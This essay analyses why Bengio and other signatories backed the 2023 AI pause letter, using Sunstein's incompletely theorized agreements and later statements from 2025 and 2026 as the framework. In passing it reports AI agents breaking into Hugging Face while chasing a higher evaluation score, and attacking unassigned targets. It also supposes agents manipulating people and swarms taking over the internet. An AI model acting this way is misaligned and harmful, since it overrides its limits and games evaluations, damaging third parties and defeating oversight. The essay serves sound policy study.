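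The incidents support some parts of the rogue AI argument much better than others. In 2023 Bengio had to rely largely on thought experiments to show how an agent might do serious harm against instructions, and the incidents gave him real cases. But they do not establish that a machine could permanently stop people from regaining control, or that superintelligence would arrive within his estimate of 5 to 20 years. Bengio drew some of this distinction himself in an AFP interview carried by The Korea Times, where he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious.

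### What remains of the 2023 reasons

On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He had given much the same list nine months earlier in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025). Loss of control comes last in both lists, but he opened the speech with the misbehaving agents, and in the AFP interview he called such autonomous action the central threat.

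Bengio's concern about concentrated power has barely changed since April 2023. He also still worries about misuse, though his example at the Security Council was terrorism rather than political manipulation. His concern about democracy and persuasion remains, but in April 2023 he feared that people would use chatbots to sway voters, and he later told AFP that AI agents themselves might form personal connections with people and persuade them to act in ways that suit the agents.

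By 2026 Bengio held the companies more responsible for the race between them. In 2023 he suspected that many people inside the companies wanted rules that would bind everyone. In 2026, when company heads were calling for a slowdown, he told the Security Council that the race resulted from the companies' own choices and that they could slow down if they wanted to. He still wanted regulation, but in the Transformer letter he doubted that enough of it would come in time. Three and a half years after calling for a six-month pause, he told AFP, "Society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place."

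At the Security Council, Bengio also said developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. This is a much clearer standard than the confidence the pause letter called for, and it puts the burden of proof on the companies, whatever the danger.

He has become less willing to trade risks off against benefits. In April 2023 he wanted to weigh each risk by its impact and probability. In an October 2025 interview, he said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, or of destroying democracies, was unacceptable (reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). By October 2026 he was writing that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this would rule out some of his own proposals, such as defensive AI, which he acknowledged in 2023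 might itself go rogue. It makes more sense as a demand that developers prove their systems safe before they build them, which he makes to protect democracy as well as human survival.

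## Other signatories, and whether different reasons can support one pause

Like Bengio, some other early signatories were thinking mostly about something other than extinction. In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, sent 143 emails asking people why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, where they expected a better response. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, mostly between 20 April and 8 May, only weeks after the signatories had decided to sign.

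Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not agree with the letter's apocalyptic scenario. But all of them thought AI development was moving too fast, and they wanted the companies, regulators or the public to take notice.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. He signed because he saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His own worries were phishing emails, lost jobs, and algorithms that pick people's news for profit until those people no longer see the same reality. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, though he wouldn't say whether it was coming.

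James Koppel, who trains software engineers, had the opposite emphasis. He worried most about extinction and thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, a figure Bengio also used in 2025. Koppel said the letter's aim was to get as many people as possible to agree on some common ground.

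Others signed for different reasons. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought a few companies would soon be more powerful than the largest states. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield was angry about careless engineering and the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the famous names on the list to get attention.

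The interviews are thin evidence about the signatories as a whole. Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, without peer review. The sample is small and includes extra MIT contacts, and about three quarters of the emails produced no contribution. People with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who agreed with every word. Bengio is not among the named contributors, though a few contributors stayed anonymous. The interviews show that people signed for very different reasons, but not how common each reason was.

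### Agreement without a shared theory

Legal scholars call this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Two judges might both rule that a city must let a group march, one because free speech helps people find the truth and the other out of distrust of city officials, without having to settle who is right. Sunstein wrote that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

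The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus". According to Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), he thought that Catholics and secular humanists could accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Sunstein's judges need even less in common, because they only have to agree about the march.

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Some researchers in the field focus on present problems such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, and others on what much more capable systems might do. Stix and Maas argued that both groups could work together on selected policies and keep their different outlooks. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they added that the real disagreements do not divide people neatly into near-term and long-term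 camps. Bengio is a good example, because he wanted to weigh every risk by the same rule.

The pause letter follows this model only partly. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", and the letter contains both. Its call to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months is fairly particular. Its demand that developers be confident of positive effects is abstract, so everyone can accept it and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

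The drafters also explained their reasons more than Sunstein would advise. In his account, people who want to agree offer no more theory than the case requires, but the drafters asked whether nonhuman minds might replace us. That question probably helped make the letter famous, but it also gave people who might have accepted the request for a pause something to disagree with.

### An example with invented numbers

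Suppose two supporters, A and B, each calculate the benefit of a pause by multiplying the probability of a disaster, the harm it would do, and the share of that risk the pause would remove. A fears misuse and B fears loss of control. The pause has a downside of 1, in the same units as the harm. All the numbers are invented.

| Supporter | Probability | Harm | Share of risk removed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
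| A (misuse) | 0.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B (loss of control) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 |
| A, if released models already suffice for misuse | 0.2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

At first both sign, because their estimated benefits, 2 for A and 5 for B, are both more than 1. Neither has to accept the other's numbers. Then researchers discover that criminals can do nearly everything A fears with models already on the market. A pause on training stronger models now removes only 2 per cent of A's risk instead of 10, so the benefit A expects drops from 2 to 0.4. A leaves, although A still thinks misuse is just as likely and just as harmful. B stays, because no released model can do what B fears.

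B's support is fragile in a different way, because it depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm. If B's estimate of the odds fell from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the benefit would fall to 0.5 and B would stop supporting the pause too.

### Where the reasons pull apart

People like A and B can agree to start a pause much more easily than to end one. A might be satisfied once governments had passed laws on watermarks, labelling and liability. B would want evidence that developers can control more powerful systems, and no law can provide that evidence. Someone with Reiner's worry might care more about limits on the companies themselves than about either of these.

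They would also disagree about how long the pause should last. A legislature can pass a labelling law in a year or two, but nobody knows how long research on control will take. Suppose a second six months would cost another 1 and remove a further 3 per cent of A's risk and 4 per cent of B's. The extra benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, so A would end the pause after six months and B would continue it.

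Whether to restrict training or release is a harder question, and the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed already disagreed about it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted to limit public access to very large models so that bad actors would adopt them more slowly. Phillip Isola of MIT would have been more comfortable if development took place only in research. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to examine OpenAI's data and training methods, but did not want the company to stop what it was doing. Koppel wanted nobody to build the systems.

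A limit on release works quite well against misuse, because criminals can't easily use a model they can't reach. It does much less against loss of control, which can happen without any customer misusing a model. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For someone who fears concentrated power, a limit on release alone could be worse than no limit, because the companies would keep the best systems for themselves.

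### Critics who shared many of the worries

Several of the letter's best-known critics had much the same worries as Vardi and Winfield. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded on AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to "divert attention from present harms".

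Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on language models the letter cited, criticised it more harshly. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they also objected to the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed.

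Bengio too rejected much longtermist writing and wanted watermarks. Winfield's complaint about content moderators is close to what Gebru and her colleagues said about labour. So the two sides differed less about which harms matter than about how the letter would affect public debate. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute thought the letter distracted from regulation needed "in the here and now" and overlooked the coming dominance of Google and Microsoft. Bengio, however, had given the concentration of power as one of his main reasons for signing.

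The signatories' best reply is that many of them signed because of present harms. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably, told Struckman and Kupiec that he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed. This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the signatories didn't care about existing problems, but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because the public read about minds that might replace us, and few readers would have known that Vardi disagreed with nearly all of the letter.

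According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued in April 2025 for treating AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, in contrast to both utopian and dystopian predictions. They did not mean that its impact would be small. They complained that both kinds of prediction treat AI as something like a separate species, and they disputed that it threatens humanity's existence. Two years after the letter, they still did not find its question about nonhuman minds persuasive.

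### Whether Bengio is a clean case

Bengio is only a partial example of someone who backed a pause without fearing extinction. In April 2023 he put deception and concentrated power first and gave long-term risks less weight because they were uncertain, but he did not dismiss them. A clear example would be a signatory who thought the chance of extinction was practically nil, and even Vardi did not go that far.

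It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Bengio gave reasons for a pause that don't depend on extinction. Whether those reasons would have been enough for him depends on numbers he never gave. In the invented example, someone who fears both misuse and loss of control can add the two benefits of a pause if the risks are separate, for a total of 7. Without the fear of losing control, her total would be 2, and she would still sign. But if released models already suffice for misuse, her total is 5.4, nearly all of it from loss of control. She would still sign, and might not notice that her reasons had changed.

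### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025, Bengio signed another Future of Life Institute statement, this time with a different request. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its short preamble lists several concerns: people becoming economically obsolete and powerless; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; dangers to national security; and possibly extinction. These concerns are as mixed as those in the pause letter, but the request is only one sentence long.

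The drafters also set two conditions for lifting the prohibition. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must hold, people with different fears can each help keep the prohibition in place. Someone like B can insist on proof that superintelligence can be controlled, while a trade unionist worried about jobs can vote against it even after scientists declare it safe. The drafters didn't specify how to measure agreement, but their conditions are still much clearer than the pause letter's "at least" six months.

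The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. Others included a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

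Their reasons varied accordingly. Hardin (2026) quoted several of them in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". Bengio still gave more than one reason. He wanted systems that could not harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use", and he wanted the public to have a stronger say.

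The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Max Tegmark said experts wanted to ban the race to superintelligence. Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The press release also defined superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than "essentially all". A government enforcing the prohibition would have to choose between these readings and would probably lose some supporters either way.

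The statement offers little to someone with A's worries, because it does not restrict existing models. Such a person might sign to slow the companies down in general, as Vardi did in 2023, but would get no protection from today's fraud or propaganda.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

In July 2026, staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,200 and said they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree on developing these tools.

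The heads of the companies went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called racing forward at all costs absurd (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed.

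Amodei listed loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the risks. But both developments that he said had convinced him concern control. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

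Instead of a pause, he proposed that companies continue to train models but take "adequate time" to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits to the pace of progress, and then governments would do the same, including authoritarian ones. He at least specified who should do the checking, which the pause letter's drafters had left open.

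Amodei's view of what governments could agree on fits Sunstein's account well. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. Almost every government fears the specific misuse that such a ban would cover, but a speed limit would require them to agree about a much more disputed danger and accept somewhat slower progress because of it.

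The company heads stressed different reasons too. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei warned of a risk to humanity as a whole, while Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). They also had a commercial interest in a joint slowdown, which would let each company be more careful without falling behind its rivals. Amodei promised that the companies could slow down without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Preserving that lead is unlikely to appeal to China's government, which would need its own reasons to support a slowdown.

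Some people who feared extinction thought the plan far too weak. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that David Krueger, who, like Bengio, works at the University of Montreal and Mila, welcomed the call but wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI. Krueger and Amodei both feared loss of control but wanted different policies.

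Amodei also wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for control research. It is much weaker against Bengio's April 2023 case, because he mainly wanted to give governments time to write laws, and they didn't need models more advanced than GPT-4 to start.
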